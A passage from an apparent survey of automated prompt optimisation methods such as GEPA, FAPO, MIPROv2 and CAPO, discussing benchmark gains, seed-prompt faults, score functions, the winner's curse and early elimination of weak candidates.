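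HotpotQA and HoVer account for almost two thirds of GEPA's total gain. On both, the feedback listed the documents that the search still had to find, which is far more useful to a proposer than a right-or-wrong score. But MIPROv2 also gained 12 or 13 points on each, so GEPA's gains there must be partly due to weak seed prompts. One of them contained little more than an instruction to produce a query from a question and a summary.

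GEPA scored 32% on AIME-2025, while reinforcement learning scored 38%. The benchmark has only 30 problems, and the model answered each five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150. GEPA may have done worse because a contest problem already contains everything the solver needs, and better instructions can't supply missing skill, whereas changing the weights might. The results for GPT-4.1 Mini fit this explanation poorly, since GEPA raised its score on the same benchmark from 49.33% to 59.33%. However, Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2026) later reran GEPA in *FAPO* and found a gain of only 1.6 points on AIME with that model.

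GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score across the six benchmarks from 53.03 to 65.22. TextGrad reached 59.14 with the same feedback and a matched budget, and two thirds of its gain came from HotpotQA.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested the rule for choosing parents by changing only that rule, on four of the benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. The greedy rule, which always revises the prompt with the highest average, as TextGrad does, gained 6.05 points over the seed prompt. Keeping the four best prompts, a beam search similar to ProTeGi's, gained 5.11 points, and drawing from the Pareto front gained 12.44. In one search that they illustrate, the greedy rule produced a better prompt at the first attempt but no further improvement in the remaining rollouts. On IFBench, the greedy rule finished more than six points below the seed prompt.

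Recombining prompts had less consistent results. In systems with several prompts, GEPA can merge two lines of descent by taking some prompts from one and some from the other. Merging increased the average gain from 12.19 to 13.33 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, but reduced it from 9.62 to 7.17 with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B.

The original scores come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The rerun by Kassianik and colleagues is stronger evidence. They tested three target models on six benchmarks, with three trials of each and Claude Opus 4.6 as GEPA's proposer. GEPA's prompts beat the starting prompts in all 18 comparisons. The gains averaged 14 points but ranged from 0.7 to 30, so the average isn't a good guide to what a particular user should expect.

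### What the new prompts add

Some of GEPA's prompts contain real advice about the task. The winning prompt for the second search in HotpotQA told the model to look for what the first search had missed. For instance, if the first summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the next query should name the region.

Other improvements come from putting answers in the form that the score function accepts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a GEPA prompt for a set of maths problems and found that it consisted largely of formatting rules, such as putting only the final answer in a box. The paper also checked the answers that had changed and found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected faulty mathematical reasoning.

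Kassianik and colleagues saw something similar when they used their method, FAPO, on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini. They sorted the failures on the development examples into 13 wordy answers that were nearly right, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. A rule to keep answers short raised validation accuracy from 39% to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer then raised it to 70.3%. The score function counted only exact matches, so both rules improved accuracy without giving the model any new facts.

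The size of an improvement therefore depends heavily on how poor the seed prompt was. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (2026) also used GPT-4.1 Mini, starting from a basic step-by-step prompt on six benchmarks of its own, where GEPA raised the average only from 66.12 to 67.71.

### A fault that the proposer never found

Written criticism can fix only the faults that the proposer thinks of. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a fault in the seed prompt that GEPA's developers supply for GSM8K. The prompt asks for two labelled fields, the final answer first and the step-by-step solution second, so the target model had to give its answer before doing any of the working.

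The target model, Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, scored 23.81% with this prompt and 13.50% after GEPA's search. Swapping the two fields by hand, without any search, gave 85.59%.

GEPA's rewrites all addressed the wrong problem. One explained what "round trip" means and warned that 250 + 375 + 320 is 945, not 940. Others told the model to check its calculations or lay out its steps more clearly. None changed the order of the fields. The proposer's changes were reasonable given the traces, which showed wrong sums that looked like arithmetic mistakes. The validation scores didn't reveal the problem either, since the best score in the pool rose from 26% to 38% on 50 questions.

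Liu, Xia and colleagues trace the failure to three weaknesses. A search inherits the structure of its seed prompt without questioning it. The proposer considers only the causes that it finds likely, and it never once suggested the order of the fields. And GEPA keeps no record of which cause each rewrite was meant to fix, so the proposer can go on trying the same kind of repair. Extra rounds are little help in this situation. If each round has a probability $\alpha$ of naming the true cause, the expected number of rounds until it does is

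$$E[N] = \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

VISTA separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model looks at the failures and suggests three possible causes, each with a label. A second model writes a new prompt for each cause. The program tests all three on the same minibatch, and the one that improves the score most goes on to the validation set. The program records the label and the gain for possible use in later rounds. In 20% of rounds, the program ignores the existing prompts and builds a new one from what the target model produces when given a blank prompt.

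With the faulty seed prompt, VISTA reached 87.57% accuracy. But most of its suggested causes come from a list that Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote by hand, and the first item on the list is an output format that puts the answer before the reasoning. When they made the model suggest every cause itself, accuracy fell to 22.97%, about the same as the seed prompt's original accuracy. Testing several rewrites at once and restarting from a blank prompt helped very little without the list, as GEPA with both additions scored 20.17%. The experiment therefore shows the value of a good checklist more than the value of a new search procedure. A checklist is easy to write, but it helps only with faults that somebody has already noticed.

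It is also unclear how general the failure is. Both proposers in the GSM8K tests, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, are small models, and a stronger one might have noticed the order of the fields. The fault mattered much less for a stronger target model. On AIME-2025, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 38.67% with the faulty prompt and 40.00% with the repaired one. GEPA raised the faulty prompt's score to 44.00% and VISTA raised it to 46.00%, a difference of three answers out of 150.

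*ESPO* (2026) shows GEPA recovering from bad seed prompts. Its experiments began with deliberately weak prompts on seven datasets, including one that told the model to lean towards "negative" when judging the sentiment of tweets. GEPA raised the average score from 31.12% to 70.91%, and ESPO's own method, which also revises prompts from errors, reached 74.67%. The likely difference from the GSM8K case is that the proposer can see a bias towards "negative" in the wrong answers and read the instruction that causes it in the prompt, while a wrong sum gives no sign that the order of two fields is the problem.

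Revision can also make a sound seed prompt worse. In *MAGE*, GEPA started with 30 training examples and a seed prompt that scored 62.4% on GSM8K, but its final prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, since a cluster of similar failures among so few examples can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

### Which examples to show the proposer

If the proposer can misread failures, it matters which examples it is given. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compared nine strategies for choosing them within one search procedure modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B was both proposer and target, and each search ran for 20 rounds. The table gives average test accuracy for five of the strategies, first across all five datasets and then without LiveBench-Math, which had by far the largest gains.

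| What the proposer saw | All five datasets | Without LiveBench-Math |
|---|---|---|
| No search (seed prompt) | 45.9 | 48.9 |
| Failures only | 53.9 | 50.4 |
| Failures and successes in balance | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| A random mix of examples | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| No examples, but each rewrite tested on three | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| No examples and no such test | 47.3 | 49.0 |

Showing the proposer only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but most of it came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. On the other four datasets, a proposer that saw no examples did as well, as long as the program tested its rewrites on three examples before accepting one. The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, since each dataset had only 100 to 150 test questions, but they suggest that on many tasks a search gains more from testing rewrites than from diagnosing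 errors. Diagnosis helps a lot when the failures have a common cause that an instruction can fix, as they apparently did on LiveBench-Math.

Revising from failures alone can also turn right answers wrong. On GPQA's science questions, the failures-only prompt fixed 26.4% of the wrong answers and spoiled 19.6% of the right ones. Because about 65% of the answers had been right, it spoiled more answers than it fixed, and average accuracy fell by 3.1 points. On LiveBench-Math, it fixed 63.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones.

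An obvious precaution is to show the proposer what it should preserve. The method in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) finds a part of the task where errors are common, adds similar examples that the target model got right, and asks the proposer what separates them. For the shop, this would mean putting the message about the new lid next to one that reads "The lid does not fit. I want my money back." The contrast would draw attention to the word "if", which a batch of unrelated mistakes might not do. In Zhou and Cheng's experiments, a balance of failures and successes beat failures alone by 0.5 points on GPQA and 3.9 points on IFBench, but did worse on both sets of maths problems.

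Another option is to collect many failures before changing the prompt. *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* sorts the errors into categories, has a model write guidance for selected categories, and adds all of it to the original prompt. This method averaged 69.08 on the six benchmarks where GEPA, which works from three examples at a time, averaged 67.71. GEPA also used 2.8 times as many tokens to find its prompts.

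### When a better prompt is not enough

Better prompts can't fix every failure. If a system searches Wikipedia three times and the answer needs a fourth search, rewording the instructions won't find the missing page. Kassianik and colleagues' method, Fully Automated Prompt Optimization (FAPO), starts with prompts and changes the system's settings or structure only if better prompts seem unlikely to solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs the system, works out which step caused each failure, and proposes one change at a time. A separate agent checks that the change doesn't leak answers or tamper with the scoring.

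FAPO beat GEPA in 15 of the 18 comparisons, with an average lead of 14.1 points. Most of that lead came from HoVer and IFBench, where the agent changed the system itself and FAPO led by an average of 33.8 points. On HoVer the agent added further searches, and on IFBench it added ordinary program code that forces answers into the required form. In the other 12 comparisons, where FAPO changed only prompts, it won nine and led by an average of 4.3 points. All three losses were on AIME, where Kassianik and colleagues regard FAPO's results as inconclusive.

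The 4.3-point lead is still some evidence that an agent with more freedom to investigate failures writes better prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search rule, because the two methods also differ in how they examine failures, how many prompts they test and how much the proposer reasons between attempts.

Kassianik and colleagues also ran FAPO on a security task where it could edit only the prompt. The target model had to assign each description of a software flaw to one of 263 standard categories. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.1% after the agent added rules for easily confused categories. A smaller model trained for security work improved from 71.0% to 73.0% with the agent's best prompt, which used the phrase "standard NVD abstraction level" to refer to how specific the categories are in the US National Vulnerability Database. Most of the remaining errors involved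 overlapping categories, such as a general label for writing outside a memory buffer and two narrower labels for particular kinds of buffer.

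## Scoring candidates and picking a winner

Every method described so far keeps or discards prompts according to a score. The score may reward the wrong thing, or it may be too noisy to distinguish a good prompt from one that scored well by chance.

### Score functions

Exact match scores an output 1 if it equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Programs usually standardize both texts before comparing them. For HotpotQA, *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* ignored capitals, articles and punctuation. For maths problems, it compared only the last boxed expression and accepted numbers that differed by less than a millionth. A prompt's accuracy is its average score over many examples, which Zhou and colleagues call execution accuracy.

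F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. (The macro-F1 in the classification experiments above is a different measure.) It combines precision $P$, the share of the output's words that appear in the correct answer, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "cracked kettle" and the model writes "the kettle arrived cracked", two of the output's three words match after the article is removed. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact match gives 0. But F1 counts matching words regardless of meaning. If the correct answer is "refund due", the output "refund not due" also scores 0.8.

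Another option is the log probability of the correct answer $y$ given the prompt $p$ and the input $x$, $\log \Pr(y \mid p, x)$. Exact match gives the same score to two prompts that both fail, but log probability can show that one made the correct answer ten times as likely as the other did. This method needs token probabilities, which many commercial APIs don't supply.

Zhou and colleagues expected this finer signal to help Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), especially among weak prompts. To test this, they generated 250 instructions for each of their 24 tasks and compared how well each measure's ranking agreed with the instructions' test accuracy. Execution accuracy agreed better, so they made it APE's default. Execution accuracy had an advantage, because test accuracy is the same kind of measure. Each comparison also used only ten test examples. Still, when correct answers are easy to count,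 a user who wants them has little reason to optimise a substitute measure.

A composite score adds several aims together. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* used

$$s = 0.45q + 0.20f + 0.20c + 0.15r$$

where $q$ is F1 or exact match, depending on the task, $f$ is 1 if the answer has the required format, $c$ is exact match, and $r$ is 1 if the model returned an answer without an error. On maths problems $q$ and $c$ are the same thing, so correctness has a weight of 0.65. A wrong answer in a proper box scores 0.35, and a wrong answer without a box scores 0.15. A prompt that only teaches the model to use the box can therefore gain up to 0.20 per example without solving one more problem. The paper used this score to steer GEPA but judged the finished prompts mainly by exact match and F1, which is a sensible division.

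Composite scores can also include cost. Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, subtract a penalty for length:

$$f_\gamma(p) = f(p) - \gamma \cdot \frac{\text{tokens in } p}{\text{tokens in the longest starting prompt}}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.05, for example, a prompt twice as long as the longest starting prompt loses 0.10 from its score. Whoever runs the search has to choose $\gamma$ beforehand, which means deciding how much accuracy to give up for a shorter prompt.

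### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose the kitchenware shop has fifty prompts, and each would sort exactly 70% of all future messages correctly. The shop scores them on 100 labelled messages. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one prompt's score, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 70% and some below, and the program keeps the one at the top. With independent errors, the highest of fifty scores lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value, so the best prompt will appear to be about 80% accurate. The shop would see a gain of ten points where there is none.

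With 1,000 messages, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the best prompt appears to score about 73%. Halving the bias takes four times as many examples. Adding candidates increases the bias slowly. Going from 50 to 100 prompts raises the best apparent score on 100 messages only from about 80% to 81.5%.

Statisticians call this selection bias the winner's curse. Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how large that part is. With independent errors, the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

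$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and $e$ is the standard error of a score. If the shop's prompts truly differ by about 3 points and the standard error is 4.6, then $h^2$ is 0.30. A winner that leads the average by ten points is probably about three points better. When Hu and Tang compared a fuller version of this formula with measured shares in nine settings, it was off by 0.064 on average, and it tended to be too optimistic when a few candidates were disastrously bad.

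If all the scores are equally noisy, the prompt with the highest score is still the best guess, even though that score is inflated.

The 80% figure holds only if the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt had its own 100 messages. But the program scores all of them on the same messages. If those messages happen to be easy, every score goes up, which doesn't change the ranking. Two independent prompts that are each 70% accurate would differ on 42% of messages, with one right and the other wrong. If they differ on only 21%, the correlation between their scores is 0.5, and the best of fifty will appear to be about 77% accurate instead of 80%.

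Using the same examples also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that, out of 100 messages, only the first prompt is right on 12 and only the second is right on 4. The first prompt leads by eight points, and only those 16 messages contribute to the comparison. The standard error of the lead is 3.9 points if the program compares the prompts message by message, and about 6.5 points if it treats the two scores as unrelated.

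A simulation can show how large a gain luck alone would produce. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* ran such simulations for two GEPA searches with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target model, assuming that no candidate was truly better than the seed prompt. In the HotpotQA search, GEPA had scored nine candidates on 100 questions. The best candidate gained at least 2.6 points by luck in half of the simulations, while the actual gain was 1.3 points. In the maths search, which had three candidates, luck produced a gain of more than 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations, and the actual gain was 6.0 points. Only the maths gain held up on the test split. The check is rough because the simulation treats candidates as independent, which they aren't.

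### What a fresh test split fixes

Scoring the winner once on new examples removes the bias from the reported figure, because those examples played no part in choosing the winner. If all fifty of the shop's prompts are 70% accurate, the winner's expected score on a fresh test split is 70%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that removing this bias is the purpose of separate evaluation data in prompt selection, since the target model learns nothing from the labelled examples. The score stays unbiased only if the shop doesn't use the test split to make any decisions. If the shop scores five finalists on the test split and keeps the best, that split becomes another validation split.

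Scoring prompts on a small test split removes the bias, but the estimated gain is still noisy. Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 examples that the search had never used, which took 128 rollouts, a tenth of the search's budget. The average bias disappeared, and the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as the gains that many searches report. Hu and Tang estimate that reliably measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred examples.

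Hu and Tang tested several rules that try to prevent lucky wins by accepting a new prompt only if it beats the old one convincingly. In searches with 16 validation examples, none reliably beat the simple rule of keeping whichever prompt scores higher. Requiring a statistically significant lead made the final prompts 7.4 and 12.3 points worse with two models on a question-sorting task, because it rejected real improvements along with lucky ones. Choosing a winner on half the examples and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind the simple rule on average, which is within the noise. A strict rule makes most sense when a bad prompt would do damage, and less sense in the middle of a search, where a later round can replace a bad prompt.

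### Dropping weak candidates early

More examples make scores more reliable, but every example costs a rollout for every prompt. Scoring all fifty of the shop's prompts on 100 messages takes 5,000 rollouts. Most of that effort goes to prompts that will lose, so the program can drop the weakest ones along the way:

| Round | Prompts tested | New messages | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
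| 2 | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| 3 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| 4 | 6 | 40 | 240 |
| Total | | | 1,980 |

The last six prompts have still answered 100 messages each, but the total is 60% lower.

This is a form of successive halving, a method for best-arm identification. "Best-arm" refers to slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler has a limited number of pulls to find the machine that pays best. In prompt search, each prompt is a machine and each rollout is a pull. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), which introduced ProTeGi, tested successive halving and successive rejects, which drops one prompt at a time. Standard successive halving gives each round an equal share of the budget, so the number of examples per prompt roughly doubles each round. With 1,980 rollouts and fifty prompts, the first round would have only about seven messages per prompt.

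Dropping prompts early can eliminate a good prompt that starts badly. Suppose one of the fifty prompts is 80% accurate and the other 49 are 70% accurate. After 20 messages, the good prompt has about a 15% chance of being in the bottom half, if errors are independent, and the later rounds add to the risk. Scoring every prompt on all 100 messages is also risky, because the luckiest of the 49 weaker prompts would match or beat the good one about half the time. Dropping prompts early adds some risk to this, but the rollouts it saves can be used for more examples in the final round.

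A good prompt can also score too low if the first 20 messages leave out the kind it handles best, such as conditional requests. Shuffling the messages helps, as does a rule like GEPA's for choosing parents, which keeps prompts that do especially well on certain kinds of messages.

The right number of rollouts is hard to know in advance. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (2024) measured how often several selection methods found a prompt at least 95% as good as the best in the pool. Adding rollouts helped a lot at first and much less later, so the paper recommends starting with a small number and adding more until performance levels off.

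### CAPO drops prompts when the evidence allows

A fixed schedule drops half the prompts even when their scores are almost level. CAPO (Cost-Aware Prompt Optimization), an evolutionary method that builds on EvoPrompt, waits for statistical evidence before dropping a prompt. Zehle, Schlager and colleagues took this technique, called racing, from research on tuning algorithms. Reducing the scoring work matters because the target model used 97% of all input tokens to score prompts, while the proposer used the other 3%.

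Each generation of prompts goes through a race:

1. The program divides the examples into blocks, each large enough for a statistical test (roughly 30 examples or more).
2. Every prompt in the race answers the same block.
3. The program compares the prompts in pairs, example by example, with a paired t-test. If it needs to keep ten prompts, it drops any prompt that more than ten others beat significantly.
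4. The survivors go on to the next block, until only ten are left or the program reaches its limit on blocks. In the second case, it keeps the ten with the best averages.

The test counts a difference as significant at the 0.2 level, rather than the usual 0.05, so it eliminates weak prompts sooner. It is still fairly unlikely to eliminate the best prompt, because it would have to wrongly judge that prompt worse many times.

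Racing saved 44% of the evaluations on average and produced good prompts sooner, but the final prompts were no better. With a budget of five million input tokens and Llama-3.3-70B as the target, CAPO scored 73.7% on GSM8K with racing and 75.0% without it, a difference within the noise. On AG News, where the task is to classify news articles by topic, it scored 88.8% with racing and 89.2% without it.

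CAPO still beat three other methods in 11 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, sometimes by a wide margin. Most of its advantage on GSM8K came from demonstrations (worked examples of the task), which CAPO can add to the prompt alongside instructions. Without demonstrations, its score there fell from 73.7% to 59.2%. When Zehle, Schlager and colleagues also removed the length penalty and racing, it scored 50.9%, the same as EvoPrompt.

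### MIPROv2 predicts which combinations will work

Demonstrations make the search much larger. If a system has two prompts, and the program can choose from ten instructions and ten sets of demonstrations for each, there are 10,000 combinations. Scoring all of them on 500 examples would take five million runs of the system.

MIPROv2 therefore tests a small share of the combinations and uses a statistical model to predict which others are worth trying. It builds on MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. MIPRO works as follows:

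1. The program runs the system on training inputs and keeps the runs that score well. Their inputs and outputs become demonstrations for each prompt.
2. The proposer model writes several instructions for each prompt. It can draw on summaries of the data and of the system's code, along with some demonstrations.
3. A statistical model called a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator picks a combination to test. It sorts past combinations into better and worse ones and favours choices that are more common among the better ones.
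4. The program scores that combination on a small random batch of examples and updates the statistical model.
5. At regular intervals, it scores the combination with the best average so far on the whole training set. At the end, it returns the best of the combinations that have had this full test.

The small batches give noisy scores, but the statistical model pools them. If one instruction does well in several different combinations, that is better evidence for it than a single high score. The choices are fixed after the second step, so the statistical model can find the best combination of the existing instructions but can't improve any of them.

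Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO with Llama 3 8B as the target and ran each method five times. The table shows test scores on five of their seven tasks.

| Task | No search | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA with extra rules for answers | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
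| Logic puzzles with nested negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

Demonstrations usually helped more than instructions. The exception was the version of HotpotQA where the required form of the answer depended on whether it was a person, a date or a place. An instruction can state all of these rules, which is more than a handful of demonstrations can show.

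The demonstrations-only column comes from random search, without a statistical model. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used the statistical model to choose the demonstrations, the score rose from 45.8 to 46.2 on HotpotQA, from 37.2 to 37.6 on HoVer and from 75.4 to 77.4 on the logic puzzles. Only the gain on the logic puzzles was statistically significant. As with CAPO, the range of material the search could put into the prompt mattered more than its method for deciding what to test.

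### Bayesian optimisation of system prompts

A statistical model is most useful when each test takes a lot of time or money, as when a company tries out a system prompt on live traffic. The usual technique is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model that predicts the score of each untested prompt and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then tests prompts whose predicted scores are high or very uncertain. The predictions rely on similar prompts having similar scores, and it isn't obvious how to measure the similarity of two texts.

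ReElicit, the method in *Embedding by Elicitation*, has a language model describe prompts with numbers. In each round, the language model reads the earlier prompts and their scores and suggests a few features that may matter, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer's format. It then rates every prompt from 0 to 1 on each feature, without access to the scores, so that they can't influence the ratings. The program fits a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for Bayesian optimisation, to the ratings and scores, and picks new combinations of ratings to try. The language model writes a prompt to match each combination, rates the draft and revises it until its ratings are close enough to the chosen ones.

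Each search tested six batches of five prompts. The paper also tried removing parts of the method. Picking the combinations at random and skipping the revisions hurt the results most, while keeping the first round's features throughout hurt them less. This suggests that the statistical model helped.

ReElicit's gains varied by task. On logical expressions, its best prompt averaged 76.8%, compared with 71.9% for APE-style sampling, the next best method. On GSM8K, the figures were 83.3% and 83.0%. These are all the best of 30 scores on the same examples that guided the search, so the winner's curse inflates them. With 250 examples and independent errors, luck could add about five points to a score of 77%. Every method had the same 30 tries, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

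### Differences between prompts and randomness in the outputs

Another source of noise remains even if the examples never change: at a temperature above zero, the target model's answers vary from run to run. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, work out how much of the variation in scores comes from this randomness. Suppose $N$ system prompts each produce $M$ answers to one question, and prompt $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of getting it right. The expected variance of their scores is $R + D$. The first part, $R$, comes from randomness in the outputs:

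$$R = \frac{N-1}{M N^2} \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)$$

The second part, $D$, comes from real differences between the prompts:

$$D = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i (p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the $p_i$. If two prompts have success rates of 50% and 60%, then with eight answers each, randomness contributes about six times as much variance as the real difference. With 128 answers each, randomness contributes less than half as much variance as the real difference.

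Gao and colleagues measured the differences between 16 system prompts and the randomness in scores, with 128 answers to each question. The differences between prompts were larger than the randomness on training questions for IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark, but smaller on problems from the 2024 AIME maths contest. They also trained a proposer model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for system prompts that worked well with a frozen target. Consistent with the measurements, the prompts improved on IFBench but not on AIME.

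Using more questions reduces the randomness in prompts' average scores, but it can also reduce the differences between them. If prompt A answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, and prompt B does the opposite, they differ by 40 points on each question, but both average 70%. As Gao and colleagues added questions, the differences shrank faster than the randomness on AIME and at the same rate on IFBench.

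Their method, p1, keeps only the few questions on which the system prompts' scores differ most after subtracting the estimated randomness. The subtraction matters because a question that every prompt answers correctly half the time produces very noisy scores but doesn't help identify the better prompt. Questions that all prompts get right don't help either. In the shop's first search, prompts A, B and C all sorted "Please refund order 114" correctly, so dropping that message would have left their ranking unchanged.

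For AIME, Gao and colleagues trained on one, two or four of the 30 problems from 2024 and tested on later contests. The table gives accuracy on the 2025 and 2026 problems with a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the target.

| Training problems | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.0 | 54.4 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 |
| Four chosen problems | 48.2 | 55.7 |
| Two chosen problems (best pair) | 54.0 | 62.2 |
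| Two chosen problems (another pair) | 50.1 | 57.2 |
| One chosen problem (better of two) | 47.8 | 55.2 |

Two problems worked better than 30, but this result calls for caution. The two pairs gave quite different results, and a smaller Qwen3 model gained only one or two points on these contests from its best pair. A large difference on a question shows only that the prompts affect that question. In the example of A and B, keeping just one of the problems would make one prompt look far better, although the two prompts are equally good overall. The method works if the habit that raises scores on the chosen questions also helps elsewhere, which only a test on other questions can show. Choosing the questions also requires many answers, since 16 prompts with 128 answers to each of 30 problems come to 61,440.

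On IFBench, training on fewer questions gave smaller gains. Training on all 64 questions raised the same model's accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on 16 chosen questions raised it to 37.4% and training on four raised it to 35.7%. Gao and colleagues argue that a prompt that helps with one IFBench question tends to help with the others, so a larger set gives a clear signal and protects against overfitting. The shop's refund task is probably more like IFBench, since an instruction to answer with one word helps on almost every message.

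## Where the labels come from and what to do without them

A standard search can score an output only if someone has already decided the right answer. Public benchmarks come with answers, but the kitchenware shop would have to pay an employee to read old messages and mark each one yes or no. The shop could also look up which messages led to a refund, but those records show its decision, which may differ from what the customer asked for.

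A search can use these labels in three ways:

- They suggest candidates. APE infers its instructions from them.
- They expose errors. ProTeGi and GEPA need to know which outputs were wrong before the proposer can work out why.
- They rank candidates. Almost every method so far decides which prompts to keep by comparing outputs with known answers.

Three substitutes can take over some of this work.

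| Substitute | Suggesting candidates | Exposing errors | Ranking candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge model that compares outputs | No | Yes, if it can recognise a wrong answer | Yes |
| People who compare outputs | No | Only if they explain their choices | Yes |
| Synthetic examples written by a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if their answers are correct |

The shop would still need some labelled messages to find out how often the winning prompt is right.

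### How many labels a search uses

Automated prompt search needs few labelled examples to write candidate prompts but many to choose among them. APE and GEPA show the model that writes prompts only three to five examples at a time, but GEPA scores each promising prompt on up to 300. GEPA used fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning, but that doesn't mean it needed fewer labels, because rollouts can reuse the same ones. The p1 method searched with as few as two maths problems, but had to pick them from a larger labelled set. Choi and colleagues found that a system prompt tuned on other tasks can reduce the data that a new task needs.

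*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* tested whether more labels lead to better prompts. GPT-4o-mini was both proposer and target, and the search used 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples. The paper compared the resulting prompts with three simpler kinds: a plain instruction, the instruction followed by all the labelled examples, and the instruction followed by the five examples most similar to the question.

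The table shows accuracy on 200 test questions per task. Cells with three figures give the results for 100, 200 and 300 labelled examples.

| Task | Plain instruction | Searched instruction | All examples in the prompt | Five similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 54.5 | 51.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 | 62.5 / 60.5 / 58.5 | 60.5 / 65.5 / 66.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 77.5 / 75.0 / 77.5 | 81.5 / 85.0 / 80.0 | 79.0 / 80.0 / 85.5 |
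| Following directions (Navigate) | 66.5 | 69.0 / 66.5 / 66.0 | 69.5 / 69.5 / 71.5 | 64.0 / 68.0 / 66.0 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 90.0 | 87.5 / 88.5 / 89.5 | 88.5 / 88.5 / 88.0 | 89.5 / 89.0 / 87.5 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 79.0 / 78.0 / 78.5 | 78.0 / 77.0 / 78.0 | 77.0 / 74.5 / 78.5 |
| Checking facts | 80.5 | 80.0 / 81.5 / 79.5 | 81.5 / 86.5 / 85.5 | 84.5 / 86.5 / 86.5 |
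| Average | 74.5 | 74.1 / 74.3 / 74.0 | 76.9 / 77.8 / 76.9 | 75.8 / 77.3 / 78.3 |

On average, the searched instructions did slightly worse than the plain one at every size, and tripling the number of labels made no difference. On individual tasks, the search changed accuracy by between -3 and +2.5 points, or at most six answers out of 200. Using the same labels as examples in the prompt worked better. With 300 labels, prompts with five similar examples got 52 more of the 1,200 test questions right than the searched instructions did, and half of that lead came from maths.

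The paper found no statistically significant differences, but it compared only the two best settings on each task. On several tasks both settings had examples in the prompt, so the tests mostly don't show whether examples work better than a searched instruction.

The search also had only three rounds and a small proposer. Half the labels went to training, so the smallest search chose its winner on just 50 questions. The plain instructions asked for an answer without an explanation, and the proposer had to preserve the output format, which probably stopped it from trying the obvious change of letting the model work through a maths problem before answering. The results are good evidence that a short search with a small proposer can waste a few hundred labels, but they don't show what a longer search with a stronger proposer would do.

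### Letting a model compare the outputs

A language model can often tell which of two answers is better even if nobody has written down the correct one. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, built a search on this ability. Their method, SPO, needs a seed prompt, a short description of what the user wants and three questions without answers:

1. The target model answers the three questions under the current best prompt.
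2. The proposer reads that prompt, its outputs and the user's requirements, and writes a modified prompt.
3. The target answers the same questions under the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares the two sets of outputs four times, in random order, because judges can favour whichever text comes first.
5. If the new outputs win, the new prompt replaces the old one.

Each round takes eight calls to a model, and the search runs for ten rounds.

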